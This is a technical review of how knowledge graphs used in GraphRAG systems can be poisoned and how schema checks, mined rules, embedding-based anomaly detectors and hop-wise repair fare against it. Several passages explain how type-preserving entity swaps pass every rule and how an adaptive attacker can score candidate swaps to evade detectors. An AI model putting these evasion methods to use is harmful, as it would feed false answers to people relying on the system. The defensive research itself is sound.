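OWL reasoning treats a missing fact as unknown, not false (the open-world assumption). If an attacker deletes (Ana, born_in, Porto), the other three triples can all still be true, so the reasoner finds no conflict. Even an axiom that every person has a birthplace doesn't reveal the deletion, because the reasoner just infers that Ana was born in some unspecified place.

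Deleting any triple can never create an inconsistency, because whatever makes all the original triples true also makes the remaining ones true. Deletion can, however, remove an inconsistency. If an attacker adds (Ana, born_in, Oslo) and deletes (Ana, born_in, Porto), Ana still has only one birthplace, so the graph passes the cardinality rule.

SHACL can detect a missing edge because it treats the graph's contents as complete. Bonino (2022), in the university lecture *Shapes Constraint Language*, calls this the closed-world assumption. The operator sets a minimum number of edges, and any node with fewer violates the constraint.

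*Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin, 2026) describes a graph of machine-learning models that predict how atoms interact. A language model extracted facts about each one from its paper and a data file, and SHACL checked the result. One rule required every pre-training run to have at least one dataset. The graph listed none for one model, AlchemBERT, so the validator reported a violation. A language model then read the SHACL report and the original sources and added the missing triple.

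A minimum count works there because every pre-training run uses a dataset, and the paper can be expected to name it. It works less well for birthplaces in a general collection, because the documents may not give them. If the documents give no birthplace for 300 of the 1,000 people they mention, a rule requiring a birthplace raises 300 alarms on the clean graph, and deleting Ana's birthplace raises one more.

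The Reasoning Readiness Score in TRIAGE, a framework of trust metrics by TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues, can drop at query time if an edge has been deleted. It is the fraction of entity pairs named in the question that are connected by a path in the retrieved subgraph. For "Was the director of Film X born in Porto?", the score is 1 on the clean graph and 0 once the birthplace edge is deleted. But "Where was the director of Film X born?" names only one entity, so the score is 1 whenever the system retrieves Film X, even if the rest of the path is missing.

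A score of 0 is also weak evidence of a problem. In the framework's proof of concept, the retrieved graph still contained every entity in the correct answer in 54.8% of runs that scored 0, compared with 93.2% of runs that scored above 0.

### Rules mined from the graph

An operator without a hand-written schema can use a program that searches the graph for regularities. *Rule Mining over Knowledge Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this example:

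born_in(x, y) and country(y, z) → nationality(x, z)

If x was born in city y, and y is in country z, then x has the nationality of z. The "if" part of this rule is its body, and the "then" part is its head. The paper argues that a fact contradicting a high-confidence rule is very likely wrong. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey, describes using such rules as constraints to remove false statements. It also warns that mined rules are usually soft, meaning they hold in most cases but allow exceptions.

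The standard measure of a rule's reliability is its confidence:

confidence = (cases where body and head both hold) / (cases where the body holds)

Standard confidence can count a missing fact as evidence against a rule. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) considers the rule that people who work for the EU speak English. If the graph doesn't record which languages Emmanuel Macron speaks, he is neither an example nor a counter-example, but standard confidence still counts him against the rule.

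A common alternative, confidence under the partial completeness assumption, leaves out cases where the graph has no relevant information. *ChatRule* (2023) illustrates it with a rule that players play for the clubs they are affiliated with. Of the three affiliations in the example, one matches a playing record. Alex is affiliated with Club 2 but is recorded as playing for Club 1, and Bob is affiliated with Club 3 but has no playing record. Leaving out Bob gives a confidence of 1/2, while standard confidence would be 1/3.

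A defender also needs to distinguish contradicted facts from unknown ones. Suppose an attacker changes only Ana's birthplace, from Porto to Oslo. The nationality rule then implies that she is Norwegian. If the graph records her as Portuguese, this conflict may expose the edit. But if her nationality is missing, the rule can add a second false fact.

People born abroad break this rule without any attack. If 5% of the people in a graph of 100,000 have a nationality other than that of their birth country, the check raises 5,000 false alarms. *FactNet* gives a rough idea of how often rules fail on a graph that nobody attacked. In an audit of edges derived by rule, 95.3% were correct when they came from a direct join, 91.8% with one hop through an intermediate entity, and 88.2% with two. A check that treats every disagreement with a two-hop rule as tampering would raise false alarms wherever the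 rule is wrong. FactNet's rules differ from mined ones, so the figures only suggest the scale of the problem.

### What TRIAGE defines and what it tested

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues turn schema and logic checks into scores. Their Schema Compliance Rate is the share of extracted triples that pass all three of these tests: the schema includes the relation, the head has an allowed type, and the tail has an allowed type. The Constraint Violation Rate is the share of the individual tests that fail. For Logical Consistency, an OWL reasoner such as HermiT checks the whole graph K, and the score is

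LC = 1 − |Conf(K)| / |K|,

where Conf(K) is the set of triples involved in at least one violated axiom.

Adding (Porto, directed_by, Ana) to the four-triple graph makes one triple in five invalid, so Schema Compliance is 0.8. One of the fifteen individual tests fails, so the Constraint Violation Rate is about 0.07. Adding (Ana, born_in, Oslo) instead leaves Schema Compliance at 1, because a person may be born in a city. If the ontology allows only one birthplace per person and declares the two cities different, Logical Consistency falls to 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The true birthplace counts against the score along with the false one, because both take part in the conflict.

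All three metrics are undefined without an ontology. That excludes a graph like LightRAG's, which has hundreds of free-form relation labels, until someone maps the labels to a fixed list. For graphs without an ontology, TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues suggest using other signals, such as the Dead Node Ratio, the share of entities with at most one edge.

TRIAGE is a framework with a proof of concept, which tested retrieval scores but not the schema metrics. The test used an existing graph of 1,836 entities and 2,839 triples, with 108 synthetic questions and no attacker. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues also caution that a connectivity score can't distinguish a correct path from a spurious one, which a defender against rewiring needs to do.

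### The missing detection rates

There appears to be no published figure for the share of errors that SHACL or a set of rules catches in a graph built by a language model, with or without an attacker. Beer and colleagues applied their check-and-repair loop to 49 models from 31 families. The AlchemBERT case shows that a rule can find a real omission, but calculating a detection rate would require a separate count of all the errors in the graph. Beer and colleagues also note that passing every SHACL rule doesn't guarantee that the facts are correct or complete.

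Their loop could also help an attacker. It repeats until no violations remain, and the repairing model consults the source documents. If an injected document gives Ana a second birthplace, the model must remove one and may remove the true one, leaving a graph that passes every rule but contains the false fact. This is a prediction from the design, since Beer and colleagues were correcting honest mistakes. An operator who expects attacks would do better to send contradictions to a person.

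In *Structure Is Not Security*, a talk scheduled for November 2026, Truta (2026) argues that schema, typing and ontology validation give false assurance when an attacker poisons a graph through the extraction step. Truta promises a reproducible demonstration, but the abstract contains no results.

### Two uniform swaps on the example graph

Suppose an operator checks the four-triple graph against some strict rules. Films have exactly one director, who must be a person. People have exactly one birthplace, which must be a city. The clean graph passes, with these two paths:

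- Film X → Ana → Porto
- Film Y → Ben → Oslo

Exchanging Ana and Ben everywhere leaves answers unchanged only for questions that pass through Ana without naming her. The birthplace of Film X's director is still Porto, as shown earlier, but the answer to "Where was Ana born?" is now Oslo.

Exchanging the two cities everywhere does more damage:

- Film X → Ana → Oslo
- Film Y → Ben → Porto

Both questions now return Oslo, which is wrong in each case. Each film still has one director and each person still has one birthplace, all of the right type, so neither swap breaks a rule.

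| Graph | Birthplace of Film X's director | Ana's birthplace | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Porto | Porto | None |
| Ana and Ben exchanged everywhere | Porto | Oslo | None |
| Porto and Oslo exchanged everywhere | Oslo | Oslo | None |

### Why the rules can't see the exchange

The result doesn't depend on the example. What follows is a derivation, and no experiment has tested it on a working GraphRAG system.

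Let G be the clean graph, and let p be the function that gives each entity its replacement. If the attacker leaves an entity alone, p returns it unchanged. The function is one-to-one, and p(e) always has the same type as e. The poisoned graph is then

p(G) = {(p(h), r, p(t)) : (h, r, t) is in G}.

Each kind of rule gives the same result on both graphs:

- **Domain and range.** The rule looks only at the types of the two ends, and p keeps them.
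- **Cardinality.** Since p is one-to-one, p(e) has exactly as many birthplaces in p(G) as e has in G.
- **Disjoint classes.** The entity p(e) has the same types as e, so it breaks the rule only if e did.
- **Inverse and symmetric relations.** If G contains both records of a fact, p(G) contains both records with the new names.
- **Mined rules.** Every case that satisfies a rule's body or head in G corresponds to exactly one case in p(G), so the rule's confidence doesn't change. A miner run on the poisoned graph would find the same rules.
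- **OWL axioms.** If the axioms mention only classes and relations, any proof of a contradiction about Ana becomes a proof about Ben when the names change, and the reverse.

The same holds for any check that depends only on types, relations and which mentions refer to the same entity. Errors already in the clean graph remain, attached to different names, so the number of violations stays the same. The Dead Node Ratio is 4/6 on the clean example, where each film and each city has one edge, and it is still 4/6 after each swap.

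The answers change because users still use the names with their original meanings. If a user asks the poisoned graph about entity e, the system follows the path that originally belonged to the entity e replaced, written p⁻¹(e), and returns the new name of the entity at the end. After the exchange of directors, p⁻¹(Ana) is Ben, whose path ended in Oslo, so the system answers "Where was Ana born?" with Oslo. After the exchange of cities, Film X still leads to the city originally called Porto, which is now called Oslo. Renaming entities in the middle of a path doesn't change the answer, so exchanging the directors doesn't affect the two-hop question.

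SHACL checks may be even easier to pass than the derivation assumes. SHACL reads types from the graph, and an extractor may infer those types from the surrounding sentence. If so, each swapped name takes the type of the name it replaces. An attacker could then swap a person with a city everywhere and still pass, because the text would describe the city as a director. Swapping names of the same type still helps the attacker avoid detection by an extractor or a reader that recognises the names.

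### What breaks the argument

The derivation assumes that the attacker changes every mention of each swapped entity, that the extractor returns exactly the renamed triples, and that no rule contains a fact about a particular name. Real attacks may violate any of these assumptions, and each violation gives a defender something to look for.

A uniform swap is most likely to fail by missing an alias. Suppose one document says that Ana was born in Porto, another says the same of "Ana M.", and a third says that Ben was born in Oslo. The attacker exchanges "Ana" and "Ben" but overlooks "Ana M.", so the documents now say that Ben and Ana M. were born in Porto and Ana in Oslo. If the system correctly recognises Ana M. as Ana, she has two birthplaces and the cardinality rule is violated. If it treats them as different people, as Microsoft GraphRAG does when the strings differ, the check misses the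 contradiction. A schema check therefore works better when the system matches names well. The same rule would catch the accident described earlier, in which replacing names one after another turns both directors into Ana.

The extractor may treat the new names differently from the old ones. Some triples will differ by chance, as they do between any two extractions. A model may also assign types based on its training rather than the text. This matters because LogicPoison puts cities and countries in one group, so a city can be swapped for a country. In HotpotQA that group holds 5,616 names, and the most frequent 5%, about 280, form most of the ring. If Porto becomes Norway, the text will describe Norway as someone's city of birth. The extractor may still label Norway a country, and the triple would then break a rule that birthplaces must be cities.

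Rules can test the meaning of some names, most clearly dates, because dates have an order. A rule that people are born before they die compares date values, so swapping 1950 with 1999 can break it. Xiao and colleagues count 8,838 dates in HotpotQA, and LogicPoison would swap the most frequent 5%, or about 440. If the graph stores dates of birth, death and release, the attack could create many impossible records, such as a person who dies before being born. A format rule might also flag places where "the 1990s" replaces a full date. No one seems to have tried either check on LogicPoison's output. An adaptive attacker could avoid both by leaving dates and numbers out of the swap.

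A swap can miss longer names that contain the swapped ones. If the attacker exchanges Oslo and Porto but the program treats "University of Oslo" as a separate name and doesn't change it, the graph will place the University of Oslo in Porto. A rule could flag universities whose names contain a different city from the one they are in, though it would also flag some correct entries.

A schema check can also catch a uniform swap if it takes types from an external ontology, because the attacker can't rename the entries in it. Suppose the attacker exchanges Ana, a film director, with Carla, a judge. Both are people, so the recogniser puts them in the same ring. A schema might require a film's director to have the type Film Director. If the extractor reads that type from the altered documents, Carla qualifies, because the sentences that described Ana as a film director now describe Carla that way.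 If the type comes from an ontology that the attacker can't edit, Carla is still a judge and the check reports a violation. The attacker can respond by exchanging film directors only with other film directors.

An ontology may also state facts about named things, such as that Porto is in Portugal. If the attacker swaps Porto and Oslo everywhere, the documents put Porto in Norway, which conflicts with the ontology as long as a city can be in only one country. Here the ontology acts as a small set of trusted reference data.

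### Exchanging only the directors' edges

A selective swap changes some edges and leaves the rest, so it might seem easier to catch. Suppose the attacker exchanges Ana and Ben only on the two directed_by edges. The graph becomes:

- (Film X, directed_by, Ben)
- (Ben, born_in, Oslo)
- (Film Y, directed_by, Ana)
- (Ana, born_in, Porto)

After the swap, the system wrongly gives Oslo as the birthplace of Film X's director, though it still answers "Where was Ana born?" with Porto. Every edge still connects nodes of the correct types. No node has gained or lost an edge, and each director still has one film and one birthplace, so the cardinality constraints hold.

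This edit passes the rules because, on a graph this small, it has the same result as exchanging Film X and Film Y everywhere. A selective swap of one pair of names can be equivalent to a uniform swap of another pair, so the earlier derivation covers it too.

The two differ only when the graph holds more facts about the films. If it also contains (Ana, director_of, Film X), and the attacker leaves that edge alone, the inverse rule fires. If Film X came out in 1950 and Ben was born in 1960, a rule that directors must be born before their films come out also fires. In both cases, a rule connects the changed edge to a fact that the attacker did not change. An attacker who knows the rules can swap the director_of edges too, or choose two directors of about the same age.

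In the one case that Xiao and colleagues work through, Quentin Tarantino becomes the director of *Gaby: A True Story*, and the swap may leave little for schema and logic checks to find. The film has one director and he has one birthplace, each of the right type. The swap would also pass a date rule, because Tarantino was born in 1963 and the film came out in 1987. To expose the change, a defender would need another fact in the graph that conflicts with it, or an outside source that names Luis Mandoki as the director.

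## Anomaly scores on edges, and models trained on corrupted graphs

An anomaly detector scores how unusual an edge is compared with the rest of the graph, so it can rank an edge as suspicious even if the edge breaks no rule. The detector might catch the false edge from *Gaby: A True Story* to Quentin Tarantino if he has few other links to the film's cast, country or language. The operator sorts the edges by score, then reviews or removes the most suspicious ones.

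Researchers built most of these detectors to find accidental errors. The detectors do well when an error puts a random entity into a fact, but much worse when the wrong entity has the right type. No one appears to have published a test of any of them on LogicPoison's output.

### Counting edges and communities

The simplest anomaly scores come from counting edges. An operator can look for nodes with unusually few or many edges, or for edges that join two communities with few other links between them. An injected document about an invented person might create a node with a single edge. An edge between a Portuguese film and a director who otherwise works only on Norwegian films would stand out as a link between communities.

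A selective swap can leave all edge counts unchanged, as exchanging Ana and Ben on their directed_by edges does. The swap may create an unusual link between communities, but a real director who works abroad also creates one. An attacker who adds text can also raise the counts on purpose. GRAGPoison's supporting facts are meant to make retrieval more likely, but they would also help the false entity evade a detector that looks for nodes with few edges.

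### Scoring an edge with TransE

Many detectors build on TransE, a method from 2013 that gives every entity and every relation a vector. Training adjusts the vectors so that, for each triple in the graph, the head plus the relation lands close to the tail. The suspicion score is the distance that remains:

d(h, r, t) = ‖h + r − t‖

Real systems use dozens or hundreds of numbers per vector, but this example uses two. Suppose training has produced Ana = (0, 4) and born_in = (0, 6). Their sum is (0, 10), so the vector for Ana's birthplace should be near that point.

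| Edge | Vector of the tail | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana, born_in, Porto) | (0.2, 10) | 0.2 |
| (Ana, born_in, Oslo) | (1, 10) | 1.0 |
| (Ana, born_in, Film Y) | (1, 0) | about 10 |

The film is far away because films take part in different relations from cities, so training has put them in a different region. Oslo is close because it is also a city. These vectors are invented, but in the experiments described below, wrong entities of the right type were also much harder to separate from true ones than entities of the wrong type were.

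True edges also have distances above zero. If 500 people were born in Porto, their birthplace edges could all have a distance of zero only if the people had identical vectors. But fitting the edges to their different films, spouses and employers requires different vectors, so training balances the errors across all these edges. If one true birthplace edge ends up with a distance of 1.2, any threshold that catches the false edge to Oslo also flags that true one.

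Training has two further weaknesses. It treats every edge as correct, so it pulls the two ends of a false edge together as it does for a true one. It also needs examples of bad edges. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Contrastive Knowledge Graph Error Detection* that earlier detectors all made these by replacing the head or tail of a real triple with a random entity. In a graph with many types, most such replacements have the wrong type, so the detector is trained mainly on errors that a schema check could catch.

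### Adding neighbours, names and language models

TransE scores each edge using only the vectors for its head, relation and tail. A graph neural network first updates each entity's vector with information from its neighbours, so the score for Ana's birthplace can reflect her films and colleagues. Other detectors process the names in an edge with a language model, so they can use what the model learned in training.

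*SERAG* (Moncla, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. One branch of its detector turns the names of the head, relation and tail into vectors with a pretrained text encoder, and a small network scores how well they fit together. The other starts from the same vectors, averages in messages from each entity's incoming neighbours, separately for each relation, and computes a TransE-style distance. The detector then puts the two branches' outputs on the same scale and weights them equally in the final score.

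MAKGED, a detector presented in *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses four fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 to judge whether a triple is correct. One copy was fine-tuned on the edges leaving the head, one on those entering it, and the other two on the corresponding edges of the tail. If the copies disagree, they exchange arguments for up to three rounds and then vote. Another model settled ties, which arose in about 12% of cases.

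### Tests with errors of the same type

The nearest published test of a selective swap comes from Liu, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption*. They used two standard graphs. FB15K-237 holds general facts, many about films and people, and its entities have about 45 edges each. WN18RR holds relations between words, with fewer than five edges per entity. To each graph they added false triples until these made up 5% of the total, and they made the false triples in three ways:

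- **Random:** replace the head, tail or relation with a random one.
- **Same relation:** replace the tail with another entity that appears as a tail of the same relation, favouring those with similar descriptions. One real error of this kind gives the comedian George Lopez the profession "disc jockey".
- **TransE-generated:** train TransE on part of the graph, then pick a wrong entity from its ten best predictions for a held-out triple.

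The second method mostly preserves types, because the other tails of born_in are places and the other tails of profession are professions. The table gives the precision of four detectors, the share of false triples among the 5% that each ranked most suspicious. A random ranking would score about 0.05. KG-BERT uses names and descriptions, CAGED is Zhang and colleagues' structural detector, and CCA, Liu and colleagues' own detector, uses both text and structure.

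| Graph | Detector | Random | Same relation | TransE-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | CCA | 0.768 | 0.453 | 0.240 |
| FB15K-237 | KG-BERT | 0.674 | 0.336 | 0.199 |
| FB15K-237 | CAGED | 0.758 | 0.331 | 0.126 |
| FB15K-237 | TransE | 0.726 | 0.304 | 0.125 |
| WN18RR | CCA | 0.807 | 0.657 | 0.545 |
| WN18RR | KG-BERT | 0.806 | 0.633 | 0.599 |
| WN18RR | CAGED | 0.486 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
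| WN18RR | TransE | 0.434 | 0.351 | 0.314 |

On FB15K-237, TransE's precision falls by more than half when the errors keep to the same relation. Adding text helps, especially on WN18RR, where the graph contains little information that a structural detector can use. Even so, CCA's precision on FB15K-237 was only 0.453, so more than half of the triples it flagged were true. That corresponds to finding about 7,400 of the 16,321 false triples and flagging about 8,900 of the 310,116 true ones, a false positive rate of 2.9%.

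The test contains as many true triples as the original dataset, so Liu and colleagues added the errors alongside the true facts, as an injection attack does. A detector could notice that Ana now has two birthplaces. A selective swap removes that clue by removing the true edge, so these precision figures may be too high for a swap.

The figures for TransE-generated errors may be too low, because some of those errors could be true facts that the graph lacks. *HaSa* (2023) checked for this by hiding 30% of the triples in versions of the same two graphs, then generating false triples from what remained. A method that chose plausible replacements recreated hidden true facts far more often than random replacement did. *CoDEx* (2020) avoided this problem by testing models on plausible triples known to be false. Models that separated true from random triples with almost 100% accuracy lost 13 to 19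 percentage points on this set, so plausible errors really are harder to find.

Li and colleagues corrupted FB15K and WN18RR by replacing entities and relations with similar ones until about 30% of the data was wrong. MAKGED's precision was 0.769 on FB15K and 0.883 on WN18RR. Both figures are well above CCA's 0.453, but errors were six times as common in this test, which raises any detector's precision. A program that called every triple correct would be about 70% accurate on this data, while on FB15K MAKGED was 77.5% accurate and KG-BERT was 76.8% accurate.

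The published figures are also inconsistent with a test set containing 30% errors, for which an accuracy of 77.5% and a recall of 0.725 would imply a precision of about 0.60 on the false triples. The test set may have contained a larger share of errors, or the published precision may be an average over true and false triples. Either way, the published precision can't be converted into a reliable false positive rate. The comparisons between versions of MAKGED are more informative. Without information from the graph, the models' accuracy on FB15K fell to 70.2%, so the surrounding edges helped.

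Precision was also low in the newest of the three studies. Moncla and colleagues used 34,064 distinct news events from ICEWS18, a graph of political events such as one government criticising another. GPT-4.1 wrote the false events, using only entities and relations from the same day's news. When one event in ten was false, SERAG had an AUC of 0.786 and a precision of 0.308, and found 45% of the false events. These figures imply that it also flagged about 11% of the real events. At the same rates, if a graph had 100,000 true edges and 20 altered by an attacker, SERAG would flag about 11,000 of the true edges and nine of the altered ones.

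This test only loosely resembles a type-preserving attack. GPT-4.1 had to reuse known names but could change their types, and it was told to write implausible events, whereas an attacker wants plausible ones. SERAG also trained on labelled examples of the false events, and more labels improved its ranking, but a defender won't have labelled examples of an attack nobody has noticed yet. When Moncla and colleagues trained on earlier days and tested on later ones, precision fell to 0.262, and the neighbour branch added almost nothing beyond the names alone.

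An operator who flags suspicious edges will also find many accidental errors. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 26% of the triples in NELL, a graph extracted automatically from the web, are incorrect. A few well-chosen swaps would be hard to pick out among 600,000 accidental errors.

### Scoring a uniformly swapped graph

A structural scorer trained on a graph after a uniform swap gives the same scores as one trained on the clean graph, for the same reason that the swap passes schema checks. This is also a derivation, not an experimental result.

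Let v(e) be the vector that training finds for entity e on the clean graph. If p(e), the name that replaces e in the swapped graph, is given the same vector, then the swapped edge (p(h), r, p(t)) has the distance ‖v(h) + r − v(t)‖, the same as the original edge. This holds for every edge at once, so the best vectors for the clean graph are also the best for the swapped one after they are reassigned to the new names. In practice training starts from random numbers, so the scores would vary slightly, but they would vary just as much between two runs on the clean graph.

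Suppose the attacker in the worked case swaps Porto and Oslo everywhere before training. The name "Oslo" then gets the vector (0.2, 10), and Ana's false birthplace scores 0.2, the same as her true one did. A graph neural network behaves the same way if it starts from nodes without names.

A scorer trained before the attack can register the swap, because its vectors belong to the old names. It still has Oslo at (1, 10), so Ana's false birthplace scores 1.0 instead of 0.2. However, an operator with a clean snapshot could just list the edges that differ from it. A trained scorer is useful mainly for facts newer than the snapshot, and TransE has no vector for a newer entity. If the documents were already swapped when the system first indexed them, the operator has no clean snapshot. Moncla and colleagues acknowledge that SERAG has this problem, because it passes messages only along edges known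 to be normal.

A detector that reads entity names has another way to notice a uniform swap. A pretrained language model may associate Luis Mandoki with Mexico City, so it could give a low score to a triple that lists a different birthplace. That association can weaken if the operator fine-tunes the model on the swapped graph, because the model is then trained to treat false facts as true. Detectors such as KG-BERT and CCA also read entity descriptions, but if those come from the attacked documents, the attacker has swapped the names there too. The language model also has little to compare a triple against when the names are private and were absent from its training data.

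A selective swap gives a structural scorer more evidence if the graph holds other facts about the exchanged entities. The four-triple graph holds none, but if it also recorded that Film X has a Portuguese cast and that Ben has only worked in Norway, the false edge could score worse than the true one. The same-relation test is the best available guide to how often this happens, and its precision on FB15K-237 ranged from about 0.30 to 0.45.

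### Attackers who know the score

An attacker can also corrupt the scorer, because the scorer is trained on the graph it checks. If the attacker adds (Ana, born_in, Oslo) together with edges recording that she studied in Oslo and married someone from there, training moves Ana's vector towards those of people from Oslo, and the false birthplace becomes less suspicious.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues built attacks of this kind in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021), using regularities that embedding models learn, such as symmetry. Once a model has learned that married_to holds in both directions, adding (Carla, married_to, Ben) raises its score for (Ben, married_to, Carla). They used inverse relations and chains of relations in similar ways. The attacks were meant to raise the scores of false "decoy" facts so that a model predicting missing links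 would rank a true fact lower. A high score also helps a false fact get past an anomaly detector.

Evidence about attackers who know the defence comes mostly from a neighbouring field, node classification with graph neural networks, where a model might predict a paper's topic from its text and citations. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 published defences in this field and found that almost none had been tested against an attack tailored to it. They then designed such attacks against seven defences, chosen to cover the main approaches.

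All seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested were less robust than their original papers had reported, and some did worse than an undefended network. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to connect dissimilar nodes. An attacker who knows this can limit the search to edges that the filter would keep. SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a simplified version meant to leave out the attacker's edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues worked out which changes survive the simplification and favoured those. SVD-GCN's accuracy on a citation graph fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

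Researchers have since tried to learn what a clean graph looks like instead of choosing one property by hand. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes hand-chosen filters as highly vulnerable to carefully crafted attacks and trains a separate network to clean the graph in several passes. *GPromptShield* (2026) also notes that an attacker can preserve whatever property the defence checks, and describes detectors trained on adversarial edges as an alternative. ProGAP, a cleaning method from *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), gave the best results in 22 of 28 attacked settings, with perturbation rates of 25% and 50%. At least one of the three attacks in that comparison, Metattack, predates ProGAP and so was not designed to evade it. A high score against Metattack therefore doesn't establish how well ProGAP would do against an attacker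 who adapts to it.

Some of these filters would not transfer to a knowledge graph even without an adaptive attacker. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) removes edges whose two ends have dissimilar text embeddings, which raised accuracy on two citation datasets under untargeted attacks. Similarity is a useful clue there because papers on the same topic tend to cite each other. A director and her birthplace aren't similar in that sense, and changing the birthplace from Porto to Oslo would barely change their similarity.

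The method Mujkanovic and colleagues describe also applies here. An attacker with a copy of the graph can train TransE on it, score every possible same-type swap, and make only those whose scores look normal.

### False triples planted to protect a graph

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method defensively. Its system, AURA, plants false triples in a company's own graph so that a stolen copy gives wrong answers. Each node and edge carries an encrypted tag marking it as genuine or false, and the owner's key lets the legitimate system discard the false ones. A thief without the key has to find them by other means, so tests of AURA also test anomaly detectors.

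AURA first finds a small set of nodes that touches every edge in the graph. It then makes two kinds of false triple around those nodes. For a false edge, it uses a link-prediction model such as TransE to find wrong entities that score highly, which might yield (Titanic, directed_by, Martin Scorsese). For a false node, it uses a language model to generate a fictitious entity of the same category, then copies the real node's edges to it. For each node, AURA keeps the candidate that changes the system's answers most.

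Most of these edits keep the entity's type, so this is the closest test so far of graph-level detectors against plausible, same-type falsehoods in a GraphRAG system. The edits are still injections, because the true triples stay in place. Wang and colleagues ran four detectors on MetaQA, a graph about films.

| Detector | What it looks for | Planted triples found or removed |
|---|---|---|
| ODDBALL | Nodes with unusual edge statistics | 4.1% |
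| Node2Vec | Ends whose learned vectors don't fit together | 3.3% |
| SEKA | Structural and semantic features together | 5.5% |
| TransE trained on the clean graph | A large distance between head plus relation and tail | 19.8% |

The last test favours the detector, since a thief would not have the clean graph, yet 80.2% of the planted triples survived. Of the questions the system had answered correctly on the original graph, it got 94.7% wrong before TransE cleaned the corrupted graph and 82.3% wrong afterwards.

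The first three results are weak evidence about an attacker who changes only a few edges. Wang and colleagues planted 252,145 triples in a graph that had 134,741, so about 65% of the combined graph was false. A detector that looks for rare patterns is at a disadvantage when most triples are false. Training TransE on the clean graph avoids that problem, but the result still depends on their threshold, and they report no false positive rate. A looser threshold would have removed more planted triples, but also more true ones.

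False triples were easier to find when AURA used only one method to make them. The check on edge statistics caught 20.7% of those made with only the language model, and the check on semantic fit caught 28.7% of those made with only link prediction. For the full system, these rates fell to 4.1% and 3.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to mixing the two kinds of triple, but a simple mixture can't explain both rates. The first rate would require at most a fifth of the mixture to be false nodes from the language model, while the second would require almost nine-tenths. Either the selection step must have affected the rates, or the detectors must have behaved differently on graphs filled in different ways.

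### Training the answering model on corrupted graphs

The operator can also leave the false edges in place and train the answering model to cope with them. *DMI-RAG*, a conference poster by Fei, Fei and colleagues, describes two training signals for this. The first uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one based on a clean graph over the one based on a corrupted graph. The second trains the model to give a retrieved subgraph an internal representation similar to that of a harmlessly altered copy and different from that of a corrupted copy.

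One model makes the harmless alterations, a second makes corruptions meant to be plausible and confusing, and the main model learns to answer despite them. As the main model improves, the second has to produce harder corruptions. Training takes three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 high-end GPUs.

The test used HotpotQA questions and a Wikidata graph, with Qwen-7B as the answering model. Exact match is the percentage of answers that match the reference answer, and the drop is the share of the clean score that the model loses when 30% of the graph is corrupted.

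| Training method | Exact match, clean graph | Exact match, 30% corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2 | 19.5 | 49.0% |
| ATM, the best earlier method | 43.1 | 30.2 | 29.9% |
| DMI-RAG | 46.2 | 39.8 | 13.9% |

DMI-RAG also lost less at lower levels of corruption. With 10% of the graph corrupted, it lost 4.2% of its clean score, compared with 12.3% for ATM. The contest between the models contributed most to the result, since removing it lowered exact match by 8.3 points. Removing the signal designed for structural damage lowered exact match by 2.2 points.

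The corruption consisted of equal parts inserted edges, deleted edges and changed relations. An entity swap is equivalent to deleting one edge and inserting another with the same relation. The test included both operations, but nothing in the set-up paired them or kept the new entity's type the same as the old one's. The test therefore doesn't measure how DMI-RAG would handle a selective swap, let alone a uniform one.

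Fei and colleagues also claim that DMI-RAG withstands three attackers who know the defence, including one who targets both training signals at once. The poster covers all three in a short paragraph, which reports that a "detection rate" stayed at 100% in one case. It doesn't define the term, whose meaning is unclear because DMI-RAG answers questions and doesn't flag edges. The poster gives no exact-match scores under these attacks, so the claim is hard to assess.

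A model trained this way would probably have difficulty with a uniform swap. The retrieved triples would fit together as well as they did before the attack, so the model could detect a problem only by recalling the real facts. HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia, which language models have usually seen in training, so teaching a model to prefer answers from the clean graph may teach it to rely on recall, which wouldn't help with private documents.

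## Checking and repairing the evidence hop by hop

A hop-wise check examines only the edges that a particular question needs, whereas an anomaly detector scores every edge in the graph. The HoG-GRAG defence (Alizadeh Noughabi et al., 2026) runs such a check between retrieval and answering. It traces the steps needed to answer the question through the retrieved subgraph and treats a hop with no answer or several answers as a sign of poisoning. It then tries to rebuild the evidence before passing it to the answering model.

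### How HoG-GRAG flags a question

HoG-GRAG needs the question split into ordered sub-questions. "Where was the director of Film X born?" becomes "Who directed Film X?" and "Where was #1 born?", where #1 stands for the first answer. A small language model, GPT-5-mini, answers each sub-question using only the retrieved subgraph. It is prompted to return every candidate answer that the evidence explicitly supports, even if other sentences contradict that answer. On the clean example graph, the first hop returns Ana and the second returns Porto.

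The program flags the question at the first hop that doesn't return exactly one candidate:

- **Hop ambiguity** means several candidates. If an attacker adds (Film X, directed_by, Ben), the first hop returns both Ana and Ben.
- **Hop failure** means no candidate. If the retriever returns only a false director, and no birthplace for him, the second hop comes back empty.

Together, these signals act like a cardinality rule that requires exactly one value, but they apply only along the question's path. They don't need a schema, so they can work on a graph like LightRAG's, but they also flag a film that really has two directors as suspicious.

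### How the repair works

The repair restarts from the first sub-question. If the retrieved subgraph contains several candidate answers, the program uses the first and saves the others. If it contains none, the program searches the full graph for an answer to the same sub-question and copies over only the evidence for the answer it picks.

If the full graph has no answer either, the program backtracks to the most recent saved candidate, discards the evidence it has gathered since that hop, and continues from there. If it has no saved candidates, it goes back one hop and looks that hop up in the full graph. Once every hop has an answer, the program builds a smaller subgraph from only the evidence for those answers.

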